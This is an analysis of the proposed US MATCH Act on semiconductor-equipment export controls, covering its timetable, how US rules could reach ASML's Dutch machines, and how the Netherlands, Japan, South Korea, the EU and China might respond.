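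These numbers don't measure how much the American controls would have stopped if the allies had copied them. Two of the three lists, a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies and a Treasury list that restricts investment, don't in themselves ban the sale of chipmaking equipment. The committee stresses that a sale to a restricted company was not necessarily illegal or even subject to a licence.

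American toolmakers also found other customers in China. From 2023 to 2024, Lam's sales to companies already under restrictions fell by about $900 million, while its sales to all the companies restricted by February 2025 rose by $2 billion, to $3.7 billion. Washington added many of these buyers to the Entity List only in December 2024. The committee suggests that Lam may have moved its sales to newer companies doing the same work. If so, part of the business lost at listed companies stayed with an American toolmaker.

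The committee's broader comparison also suggests that toolmakers differ mainly in timing. American sales to a Chinese company largely stopped once it was restricted, while Dutch and Japanese sales often continued. In 2024, two of the American companies earned 20% of their worldwide revenue from Chinese companies that were under restrictions by early 2025, and ASML and Tokyo Electron together earned 19%. But only 2% of the American companies' revenue came from buyers already under restrictions when they bought the equipment, compared with 9% for the two allied companies.

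Controlling newer immersion machines but not older ones had a clearer effect. When the Dutch controls ended orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, buyers turned to the next-best model, and Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled within a year. China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024.

Sales to restricted companies may have started to fall. Partial figures for early 2025 show ASML and Tokyo Electron selling less to them than in 2024, though still more than in 2022. A few months of data can't show whether the two suppliers changed their policy or only delayed some deliveries.

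### The MATCH Act's timetable

The MATCH Act would require the US government to seek allied agreement first and act alone if that failed. The table follows the US House of Representatives' June amendment. Its dates apply if the Act becomes law on 31 December 2026.

| Deadline | What officials must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Start talks with allied supplier countries | 31 December 2026 |
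| 90 days | Complete the first review of equipment and factories | 31 March 2027 |
| 120 days | Report to Congress on the talks | 30 April 2027 |
| 240 days | Control American chokepoint equipment, and either certify that all allies have matched the controls or list those that haven't | 28 August 2027 |
| 300 days | Certify or list, if they have used the one extension | 27 October 2027 |

Talks with allies would begin three months before officials had to finish the first list. Until that list was finished, diplomats could ask an ally to control the items on the minimum list but couldn't say what else it would have to cover. The June amendment adds an instruction, absent from the April text, for officials to consult allies during the review.

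The 120-day report would describe any agreements, name the countries that had not adopted the controls and assess what incentives might persuade them to do so. The Act offers no incentives, but the House Select Committee has suggested lower tariffs, better terms in trade deals and joint investment in the equipment industry.

At 240 days, officials would have to certify that every allied supplier country had put two sets of controls in place. One would cover chokepoint equipment for any buyer in a country of concern. The other would cover any item going to advanced chip factories or Chinese toolmakers that is, or could be made, subject to US export rules. Both would carry a presumption of denial. An ally could instead use "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect".

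"All allied supplier countries" probably means more than the Netherlands and Japan, because chokepoint equipment includes components. Germany could qualify because Zeiss makes optics for ASML there. South Korea, Israel and Malaysia could qualify if toolmakers build listed machines there. A delay in any one of these countries would prevent the certification.

If officials couldn't certify, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls. The main extension would apply to equipment from countries listed as not having matched them. If Japan complied and the Netherlands didn't, this extension would cover ASML's Dutch machines but not Tokyo Electron's Japanese ones. The new licence requirement for servicing isn't limited to the listed countries, so a Japanese company could need a US licence to service an advanced factory because the Dutch government had missed the deadline.

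### How much time would allies have?

The Commerce Department could extend the 240-day deadline once, by up to 60 days. It would have to certify that the extension served US national security despite the risk of stockpiling, and that an allied government was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards adopting the controls. The US House's April substitute would also have required the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy to agree. The June amendment requires only coordination with them.

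The extension applies to the certification but not to the rules for American equipment. For up to 60 days, controls could therefore apply to American toolmakers but not yet to their allied competitors. Under another clause, nothing in the Act directs officials to impose unilateral controls unless allied controls have the same practical effect. Officials might rely on this clause to delay the American rules too, but the amendment doesn't specify how the two provisions interact.

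Stan reports a 150-day period in the December text. If the Act becomes law on 31 December and the period starts then, it would end on 30 May 2027. If the December text also keeps the 90-day review, allies could have as little as 60 days after seeing the complete list.

Past coordination took longer. The table shows how many days passed between each starting point and the allied rule taking effect.

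| Starting point | Allied rule | Days |
|---|---|---|
| US rule of 7 October 2022 | Japan, 23 July 2023 | 289 |
| US rule of 7 October 2022 | Netherlands, 1 September 2023 | 329 |
| Understanding of late January 2023 | Japan, 23 July 2023 | About 177 |
| Understanding of late January 2023 | Netherlands, 1 September 2023 | About 217 |
| US control of 17 November 2023 on older immersion machines | Netherlands, 7 September 2024 | 295 |

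Neither ally would have met a 150-day deadline in 2023, even counting from the day they agreed in principle. Both would have met a 240-day deadline counted from that day, but neither would have met one counted from the American rule. Governments might move faster under a firm deadline, and they now have lists they can amend. But they would have to accept much broader controls than in 2023, and negotiating those could take longer than drafting them.

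### How US rules would bind a Dutch machine

US rules can reach a machine that ASML assembles in the Netherlands through parts that come from the United States. Some of the lasers in ASML's immersion machines, for example, come from its subsidiary Cymer in San Diego, California.

If an ASML machine sold for $60 million and contained a $5 million Cymer laser but no other controlled American parts (illustrative prices), the laser would make up 8.3% of the machine's value. Under the ordinary 25% de minimis threshold, ASML wouldn't need a US licence to ship the machine to China. Under a zero threshold, the laser, or even a $500 controlled American part, would bring the whole machine under US rules. US officials had no zero threshold to apply to ASML's EUV machine in 2019, so they could not claim jurisdiction over it.

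The laser would count as controlled content only if exporting it on its own to China required a licence, as it would if officials put light sources on the chokepoint list.

ASML could try to avoid the problem by using Gigaphoton's Japanese lasers, but the chips in the machine could still bring it under the foreign direct product rule. The June amendment covers machines with chips "presumptively" made with American technology or equipment, so officials would not have to trace each chip's origin.

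Officials could remove the Netherlands from the list of exempt countries, but that would affect only the machines that the present rule covers. The committee notes that the rule covers fewer kinds of foreign equipment than the controls on American equipment do. The Commerce Department would have to add to the rule any machines on the chokepoint list that it does not already cover.

Officials could also restrict the laser without claiming jurisdiction over the finished machine. Cymer would need a US licence to ship a laser to ASML for a machine going to China, but could still supply lasers for machines going to Taiwan or the United States. The rule would govern an export from California, which is plainly within US jurisdiction. The June amendment allows officials to restrict "the end-uses of essential components".

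This approach depends on how easily the foreign toolmaker can replace the component. ASML could reserve Cymer lasers for other customers and install Gigaphoton lasers in machines for China, if Gigaphoton could supply enough. The United States would then need Japan to restrict Gigaphoton, or have to claim jurisdiction over its lasers on the basis of the chips inside them. A component with no supplier outside the United States would give Washington more control than a laser with two suppliers.

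The December text may rely partly on component controls. The ban on US technology that McGuire described to Shepardson and Freifeld is consistent with such controls, but also with a zero de minimis threshold.

ASML already seeks US permission for some exports. In 2023 and 2024 it applied several times for US licences to send items to its repair subsidiaries in China and to SwaySure and SiEn, two Chinese chipmakers that the committee links to Huawei. The committee reviewed applications that involved a repair subsidiary and either chipmaker, and found none that had been approved. The MATCH Act would extend the need for US permission from certain American items to the machines themselves. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put ASML's at-risk sales at up to $9 billion.

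### When US controls would end or return

If an ally adopts matching rules, US officials "may" remove or change the extended US controls on items from that country, which could end most of the direct US control over its companies. The officials would first have to give Congress their evidence and explain how they would monitor the ally. The June amendment would not require them to remove the controls, so the companies could remain under US jurisdiction even if the ally matched every US rule.

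The rule for bringing the controls back is stricter. If officials decided that an ally had "materially weakened" its controls, they would have to notify Congress and reimpose the US controls within 60 days. Under the amendment, weaker licensing practices would also count, even if the ally's law stayed the same.

Suppose the Netherlands adopted a presumption of denial for the NXT:1980i in 2027 and the United States lifted its own control. A new Dutch government might then approve 20 of the machines for Chinese car-chip factories in 2029. US officials could conclude that the Dutch no longer applied the presumption in practice, in which case ASML would again need American licences. The amendment doesn't define "materially weakened", so officials would have to decide whether 20 approvals, or as few as two, met that test.

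This would give Washington continuing influence over Dutch licensing decisions. It would also make matching the US rules less attractive, because a government that adopts its own controls usually expects to decide when to make exceptions. Under the Act, it could do so only as long as the United States considered the exceptions minor.

### Is a threshold or a finding easier to coordinate?

Governments have already copied technical thresholds from one another, as with the overlay limits for immersion machines. The 2023 Dutch rule set a limit of 1.50 nm, and the United States adopted the same limit a few months later. The United States then set a looser limit of 2.40 nm for older machines, which the Dutch government adopted in 2024.

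The European Union can copy thresholds too. In 2025 the European Commission added several kinds of chipmaking equipment to the EU's common control list, although Wassenaar had not formally adopted those entries. Toolmakers in Germany or Austria then had to check their machines against descriptions similar to those that applied in the Netherlands.

A market-dominance finding is harder to adopt because it may not provide a legal reason for a control. Trade policy belongs mainly to the EU, but EU law lets a member state add its own export controls for reasons of public security or human rights. A Dutch minister can argue that a machine threatens public security because it helps make chips for weapons. China's inability to build the machine doesn't show that the machine is a threat, so the minister would need separate evidence of its military uses, especially for older machines.

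Japan has a similar difficulty. Its export control law is based on maintaining international peace and security, and the government presented its 2023 controls as a way to prevent military use, without naming China as the target. The law does allow controls on particular destinations, so Japan could adopt a control based on Chinese dependence. But it would have to defend it as a security measure and give up some of its diplomatic caution.

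International trade rules generally forbid restrictions on exports but make an exception for essential security. China challenged the US chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. If officials justified a control mainly by the allies' hold on the market, China could more easily argue that the control's real purpose was commercial.

The governments would also need to agree on the facts. Suppose US officials concluded that Chinese etching machines were not yet comparable, while Japanese officials, with better information from Tokyo Electron, concluded that they were. Japan could then refuse to control its machines, and the United States could put Japan on the list of countries that had not matched US controls.

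They could have this disagreement at every annual review. But the June amendment sets only one deadline for certifying that allies have matched American controls, 240 days after the Act becomes law, and gives allies no new period for equipment added in 2028 or later. Officials might give them no extra time, or might leave new gaps open while talks continued. The Act would still require an annual certification that every export of chokepoint equipment to a country of concern needed an American or allied licence, so Congress would probably hear about such gaps.

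Combining the two tests would make coordination easier. If US officials chose machines by market dominance but defined them by technical thresholds, the Dutch and Japanese governments could adopt the thresholds on their own security grounds without endorsing the US finding of dominance. They would still have to accept the presumption of denial, which may be harder for a government that now decides case by case.

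Wassenaar's criteria for choosing dual-use items already combine market and technical tests. Members are expected to consider whether buyers can get an item from countries outside the arrangement, and whether members can write a "clear and objective specification" of it. Governments have therefore long accepted that other sources of supply should influence what they control, but they usually define the controlled items in technical terms when they write the law.

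## How are partner governments likely to respond?

The Dutch government has publicly rejected the MATCH Act, and the European Commission has criticised it. South Korea's two big memory-chip makers would get an exemption for their existing factories in China. But public statements are only a partial guide to what governments would do if the bill became law. In early 2023 a senior Dutch trade official warned that the Netherlands would not "summarily accept" new US restrictions, according to Silicon UK's *Dutch Minister Queries Compliance Over US Chinese Export Controls*, but the country had its own controls in force by that September.

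### The Netherlands

The Dutch government mainly objects to the United States setting rules for companies outside its borders. In written answers to parliament in May 2026, it said that it opposed the bill's extraterritorial effect.

Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma took this objection to Washington in June. Sterling and Alper report in *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill* that he shared the aim of keeping sensitive technology out of dangerous hands but did not want "cooperation by force". On the same trip he signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that coordinates AI supply chains. Darroch (2026) reports in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* that the Dutch government hoped this would convince Congress that it was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions.

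For a while the Dutch were optimistic. In September Prime Minister Rob Jetten was confident of a compromise (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten*, 2026), and in November Sjoerdsma said the talks were making good progress. Then the Nvidia scandal increased support for the bill in Congress, and Dutch statements became sharper. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the foreign ministry as calling extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He also said the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass (DutchNews.nl, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026).

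In early December Jetten criticised the bill again, this time beside President Emmanuel Macron in Paris. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026) describes the Netherlands and France as joining forces. The Dutch parliament then took the unusual step of writing directly to Congress. It warned that the bill would replace partnership with coercion, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026).

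The Dutch have left themselves some room to compromise. Parliament's motion asked Congress not to pass the bill "in this form", and Jetten spoke of finding "a common solution", according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). But Sjoerdsma has said that the Netherlands "cannot accept this law coming into effect", so adopting matching rules soon afterwards would be embarrassing.

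ASML depends on China less than it did. Dutch MPs put China's share of its 2025 revenue at 33%, while CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* puts it at 27%. The two figures may differ because one leaves out servicing. ASML expects about 20% for 2026. Estimates of what the bill would cost the company measure different things:

| Who made the estimate | What it measures | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Morningstar, an investment research firm | Sales in China at risk | €5–7 billion |
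| JP Morgan | Cut in its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue | 10% |
| Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief | Loss from a full servicing ban | 14–15% of revenue and 16–17% of operating income |

Dassen's estimate of 14–15% of ASML's revenue, reported in IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), probably includes more than servicing. ASML's revenue in 2025 was €32.7 billion, so that share would be €4.6–4.9 billion. According to IO+, the usual estimate of ASML's service revenue in China is only $1–1.5 billion.

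ASML could absorb a loss of this size. Its sales in the third quarter of 2026 were a record €11.7 billion, so Morningstar's range is about half of one quarter's sales. Morningstar also thinks ASML could redirect most of the Chinese demand elsewhere.

ASML's political case therefore relies less on its own losses than on the warning that the bill would speed up Chinese toolmaking and provoke retaliation. Some Dutch critics add that their government has given in to Washington for years, even though ASML is Europe's strongest source of geopolitical leverage. They also complain that American companies keep getting exemptions. For example, Nvidia could keep selling advanced chips to China in return for paying the US government a quarter of the proceeds.

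The Dutch government has the power to match the American rules. In 2023, both the Netherlands and Japan controlled items that the Wassenaar Arrangement doesn't cover, although CSIS claims that neither can. The Dutch minister did this by ministerial regulation, which doesn't need a vote in parliament. The obstacle is mainly political, because a broad majority in parliament has just voted against the bill.

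### The European Commission and EU law

Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said in early December that allies should agree export restrictions through consultation and not impose them unilaterally, according to IO+. Each EU country does its own licensing and enforcement, so the Commission can't grant or refuse ASML's licences, but it could use two EU laws designed to counter foreign pressure.

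The older EU instrument is the blocking statute of 1996, which the EU adopted in response to US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex and lets them sue for damages that those laws cause. It would cover the MATCH Act only if the Commission added the act to the annex, and the European Parliament or the EU governments could object. The last such update, in 2018, took about two months.

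If the Commission added the MATCH Act to the EU's blocking statute, ASML could not comply with both US and EU law. It could ask the Commission for permission to comply with the act, on the grounds that refusing would cause serious damage. Such damage seems likely, since ASML needs lasers from its American subsidiary Cymer and sells to American chipmakers. The precedent is also discouraging, because the statute didn't stop large European companies such as Total from leaving Iran after the United States restored sanctions in 2018.

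The newer law is the anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023. It applies when another country restricts trade or investment, or threatens to, to make the EU or a member state change its policy. The MATCH Act seems to fit this description, because it threatens US controls on ASML's machines unless the Dutch government changes its export rules. The US government would answer that it is protecting national security and acting within its own jurisdiction.

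Using the instrument takes several steps:

1. The Commission investigates, normally for up to four months.
2. EU governments decide by a qualified majority whether coercion exists, normally within eight to ten weeks.
3. The Commission tries to negotiate a solution.
4. If that fails, the EU can respond with tariffs or with limits on investment, public contracts or exports.

The first two steps alone could take about six months, longer than the 150 days allies would have. The Commission could start earlier, since the instrument also covers threats. It would still need the support of many governments that have no toolmakers and may not want a trade conflict with the United States over ASML.

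The EU also wants to keep working with Washington. Sterling and Alper report that it expects to join Pax Silica. CSIS warns that US action against a single member state would undermine the Commission's attempts to build a more unified export control policy.

### Japan

The Japanese government has been much less prominent in this dispute. News reports on the December lobbying describe Dutch, French and EU efforts but no Japanese campaign. Japan also avoided publicity in 2023, when it introduced controls without naming China and brought them into force before the Dutch did.

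The choice of test matters more to Japan than to the Netherlands, whose most important machines are on the June minimum list anyway. Tokyo Electron made 44% of its sales in China in its 2024 financial year, more than twice the share that ASML expects for 2026. Nikon's immersion machines are also on the minimum list. Canon's i-line machines fall outside the present thresholds, but the market-dominance test might cover them.

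If Japan matched the US rules, Tokyo Electron would lose the advantage it now has in selling to Chinese companies that its American rivals can't supply. It would not necessarily be at a disadvantage to those rivals, because they would face the same restrictions.

Japan depends on the United States for its defence, so it has less room for an open confrontation with it. But Japan has long experience of Chinese pressure. In 2010, during a dispute over Japan's arrest of a Chinese fishing captain, China cut off shipments of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. CSIS adds that President Trump's recent comments about Japan have made closer cooperation harder to defend at home. Japan's most likely response is quiet bargaining over which machines to include.

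### South Korea

South Korea already has much of what it needs from the bill. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China, and their existing factories there would probably be exempt from the new countrywide equipment controls, according to Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026).

The two companies could also gain from controls on their Chinese rivals. CSIS reports that memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 and expects the shortage to last into the 2030s. It warns that cutting off CXMT and YMTC would push prices up further, which would hurt companies that buy memory chips but help those that sell them.

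South Korea's own toolmakers are more exposed. Busan Ilbo reports that the December text lists thermo-compression bonders and hybrid bonders alongside ASML's immersion machines. Both tools join chips together, the first with heat and pressure and the second by connecting the chips' copper contacts directly. Manufacturers use thermo-compression bonders to stack memory for AI chips. South Korea's Hanmi Semiconductor is a leading maker of these bonders, so South Korea could count as an allied supplier country with its own controls to adopt. The Dutch company BESI leads in hybrid bonding, which gives the Netherlands another company to defend.

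China can also put pressure on Samsung and SK Hynix. CSIS reports that the two companies have received one-year waivers from China's quota for domestic equipment, which let them import foreign DUV machines. If South Korea adopted the American controls, China could refuse to renew the waivers and block imports that the US exemption allows.

### Germany and Taiwan

Germany is exposed mostly through suppliers. Zeiss sells its lithography optics only to ASML, so it would lose business if ASML sold fewer immersion machines. Chinese retaliation against European industry could also hurt German companies. Bernd Lange, a German member of the European Parliament, and his Dutch colleague Bart Groothuis have argued that the bill's selective enforcement could weaken European trust in US leadership on technology. They do not speak for their governments, but such criticism would make it easier for Germany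 to support the Dutch in Brussels.

Taiwan is less likely to object. It relies on the United States for its security and has endorsed Pax Silica without signing it. The exemption for existing foreign-owned factories should cover the factory that TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, has in Nanjing, China. Taiwan matters to the bill mainly because its factories make many of the chips that can bring a Dutch or Japanese machine under the foreign direct product rule.

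### How China can press these governments

China's strongest means of pressure is its control over materials. In July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their rules on immersion lithography machines, it announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. On 4 April 2025 it required export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Such magnets are needed in cars, missiles and the motors that position the wafer in lithography machines.

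Triolo argues that US technology controls drove Beijing to build this licensing system, and that the system will constrain US action against China for a decade. But the 2025 licences came two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so chip controls were probably not the only cause. China can now delay shipments to a particular country or company without announcing a new sanction. It expanded the system in October 2025, then suspended the expansion.

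The Nexperia dispute showed how quickly such pressure can spread. Nexperia is a Dutch maker of simple chips with a Chinese owner, Wingtech. In September 2025 the US government issued its affiliates rule, which extended restrictions on listed companies to firms at least 50% owned by them. CSIS says that pressure connected with the rule was part of the reason the Dutch government took control of Nexperia. China retaliated, and the resulting chip shortage stopped production as far away as Honda's factories in Mexico. The United States soon suspended the affiliates rule, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

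China has also made it riskier for foreign companies to obey US law. In April 2026 it issued supply chain security regulations that combined its export control and anti-sanctions powers. IO+ reports that under Chinese decrees, foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

Suppose ASML has promised to maintain ten immersion machines at a Chinese factory until 2030. If it needs a US licence and doesn't get one, it can stop work and face a claim in a Chinese court, or continue and face penalties in the United States. ASML has employees, warehouses and a repair centre in China, so it couldn't easily ignore a Chinese judgment.

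Allied governments might reduce their exposure by letting Washington impose the controls. When the Dutch extended their licensing to two older immersion machines in September 2024, China's commerce ministry said it was "dissatisfied" but mostly criticized US coercion, Reuters reported. A Dutch minister could tell Beijing that the new controls are American and that the Netherlands opposed them. This would not protect ASML from a Chinese lawsuit, but it might protect other Dutch industries.

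### Five possible responses

Partners could adopt the US rules in full, including the control list, the presumption of denial and the servicing rules. The nearest precedent is the Dutch decision in 2019 not to renew ASML's licence for an EUV machine, but that involved one machine and no new law. Partners would be more likely to adopt all the rules if the Netherlands and Japan moved together, so that neither lost business to the other, and if Washington offered something in return, such as lower tariffs. Full adoption would produce the strongest control, because Chinese buyers would have no allied toolmaker to turn to and Washington would not have to enforce its rules on foreign companies.

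They could also match a narrower list, as both allies did in 2023 when they controlled selected machines but did not copy the broader US restrictions on advanced factories. They would be more likely to do so again if US officials kept the first chokepoint list short or accepted other controls as having "the same practical effect". A narrower list would still block the most advanced machines, but Chinese chipmakers would buy the best machines left off it. That happened after the first Dutch controls, when Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled.

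A third possibility is that partner governments adopt matching controls but grant licences leniently. In September 2024 the Netherlands took over from the United States the licensing of two immersion machines. ASML said it expected no change to its business, according to Tom's Hardware's *China vexed at expansion of ASML chip tool export controls*. When the Netherlands extended its controls to measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025, ASML could again apply for licences in The Hague instead of Washington, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*.

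This approach would appeal to a government that wanted to regain its say over licences without provoking China. The law would look strict, but many sales could continue. Under the June version of the bill, US officials would have to restore US controls if they found that an ally's licensing practice had weakened its rules, so lenient licensing might work for only a year or two.

Delay is the easiest response, because it requires no decision. Dutch and Japanese controls have taken six to eleven months to follow an agreement or a US rule. Partners would have more reason to wait if they thought Congress might change course. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considers the bill too broad and wants amendments, and the Act would expire after five years in any case.

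Chinese chipmakers could use the time to stockpile, but ASML's production limits how many machines they could buy. At its 2025 rate, the company would ship about 54 immersion machines in 150 days. Even if all of them went to China, they would add only about 15% to an estimated fleet of 350. Spare parts would be easier to stockpile.

Finally, partners could resist through EU law or the World Trade Organization. The EU's blocking statute is a precedent for such a law, but it doesn't show that one would work. Resistance would become more likely if the United States applied its rules to many European companies at once, or combined them with new tariffs. Resistance probably wouldn't free ASML to sell, given the company's ties to the United States, but it could make European governments less willing to share intelligence on Chinese buyers or to agree on the next round of controls.

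A government could combine several of these responses. The table gives a rough judgement of how likely each is in the first year after the bill becomes law, if Congress passes it with the 150-day deadline.

| Response | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matching | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Matching a narrower list | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Matching on paper with lenient licences | Likely | Possible | Possible |
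| Delay beyond 150 days | Very likely | Likely | Possible |
| Legal or trade resistance | Possible, through the EU | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The Netherlands would most likely miss the deadline, let the American rules take effect and then adopt its own version to regain control of licensing. It did this with the two older immersion machines. South Korea has less reason to delay because the factories in China, its main concern, are already exempt.

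### Would toolmakers remove American parts?

Toolmakers could also try to escape US jurisdiction by redesigning their machines. ASML, for example, could replace Cymer's lasers with Gigaphoton's in machines for China. How much this would help depends on the US rule:

| US rule | What a toolmaker would have to remove |
|---|---|
| Limits on shipping a particular component | That component, if another country sells a substitute |
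| De minimis rule at 25% | Enough controlled American parts to bring their share down to 25% |
| De minimis rule at zero | Every controlled American part |
| Foreign direct product rule | Every chip that comes from a factory using American equipment |

The last condition is nearly impossible to meet today because almost every chip factory uses American equipment. A factory with only Chinese equipment could eventually supply simple control chips, but European and Japanese toolmakers would then depend on China for parts. ASML would find a redesign especially hard because it makes important parts in its own American factories.

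The satellite industry offers a precedent. In 1999 the United States put commercial satellites under its strict arms export rules. The French-Italian company Thales Alenia Space responded by selling satellites that it said contained no controlled American parts, and some of them flew on Chinese rockets. US officials later found that some of the parts did fall under American rules, and the company gave up the product line. After American manufacturers complained of lost sales, Congress loosened the restrictions in the defence bill for 2013.

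Chipmaking machines are harder to redesign than satellites, and a change of laser or control system can affect overlay. Removing American parts is therefore unlikely to save ASML's sales in China during the five years of the Act. Toolmakers might still avoid American suppliers when they design machines for the 2030s, to guard against future rules. American component makers would then lose business in every market.

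### Does pressure work?

Supporters of the bill believe allies will align when US pressure is credible. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, says the Netherlands and the United States share a security interest. He expects China to develop its own toolmakers with the help of ASML's machines and eventually drive foreign suppliers out. On this view, the Dutch would protect ASML better by stopping sales now.

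Supporters of the bill can take some encouragement from the Dutch government's past responses. It stopped the EUV sale after American lobbying, joined an understanding with Washington in 2023 within weeks of saying it would not simply accept new rules, and added two more machines to its control list in 2024 after the United States had claimed jurisdiction over them. It has also said that it is preparing for the bill to pass, which suggests that it will not rely on resistance alone.

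Critics reply that those decisions came from negotiations that let each government present the result as its own policy. CSIS says the Dutch and Japanese took many of their steps discreetly to limit Chinese retaliation. A public deadline set by Congress would make that much harder.

CSIS also doubts that the Bureau of Industry and Security could negotiate the details. The bureau has lost many experienced officials, cut back staff contacts with foreign governments and restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings. A government that wanted to match the rules might struggle to find someone in Washington who could tell it whether a particular licensing policy was strict enough.

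The 2024 case supports part of each argument. US pressure led the Dutch to change their rules within ten months. But ASML expected to sell as before, so the immediate effect was to change which government issued the licences. Credible pressure has usually led allies to adopt some controls, but not yet to accept a presumption of denial for older machines across all of China. The MATCH Act would apply much stronger pressure than the US did in 2024, but it would also seek a much larger concession.

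### What partners might accept

No partner government has publicly chosen between technical thresholds and a market-dominance test. Dutch policy fits thresholds better. In December 2024 the Dutch government told parliament that export controls serve to strengthen security and prevent undesirable end uses. It could defend a limit on overlay on those grounds more easily than a control based on a finding about Chinese supply.

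Dutch policy could support a market-dominance test. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch government (2023) listed avoiding unwanted strategic dependencies and keeping Dutch technological leadership among the aims of its export controls. A minister could argue that selling China the machines it can't make would help it overtake ASML. But the aim of keeping technological leadership could also justify continued sales, since they fund ASML's research.

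The Dutch also prefer to judge licences case by case, according to IO+. That preference is a bigger obstacle to agreement than the choice of test. Even if Washington dropped the market-dominance test and kept only the immersion machines in 3B001 and 3B993, all of which the Dutch already license, the two governments would still disagree about whether to sell an NXT:1980i to a factory that makes chips for cars. A compromise could set a presumption of denial for advanced factories and case-by-case review for older ones, and apply the same policy to servicing. That would require Congress to soften the bill, or officials to read "the same practical effect" generously.

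Partners have also indicated what they want in return. In October 2024 the Dutch government told parliament that it sought effective measures and a level playing field, so it would want assurance that American and Japanese companies faced the same limits. Šefčovič wants consultation before any decision. The defence bill might also answer part of the complaint about Nvidia, because it includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would require the Commerce Department to refuse licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to Chinese companies.

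Membership of Pax Silica has so far given the Dutch little protection from the bill. Help with Chinese retaliation might be worth more to them. The United States and Japan could promise to share stocks of magnets, or help pay for other supplies, if China stopped shipping magnets to the Netherlands because of a new control. Without such a promise, a government that adopts the controls early may face retaliation alone, while one that waits can blame Washington.
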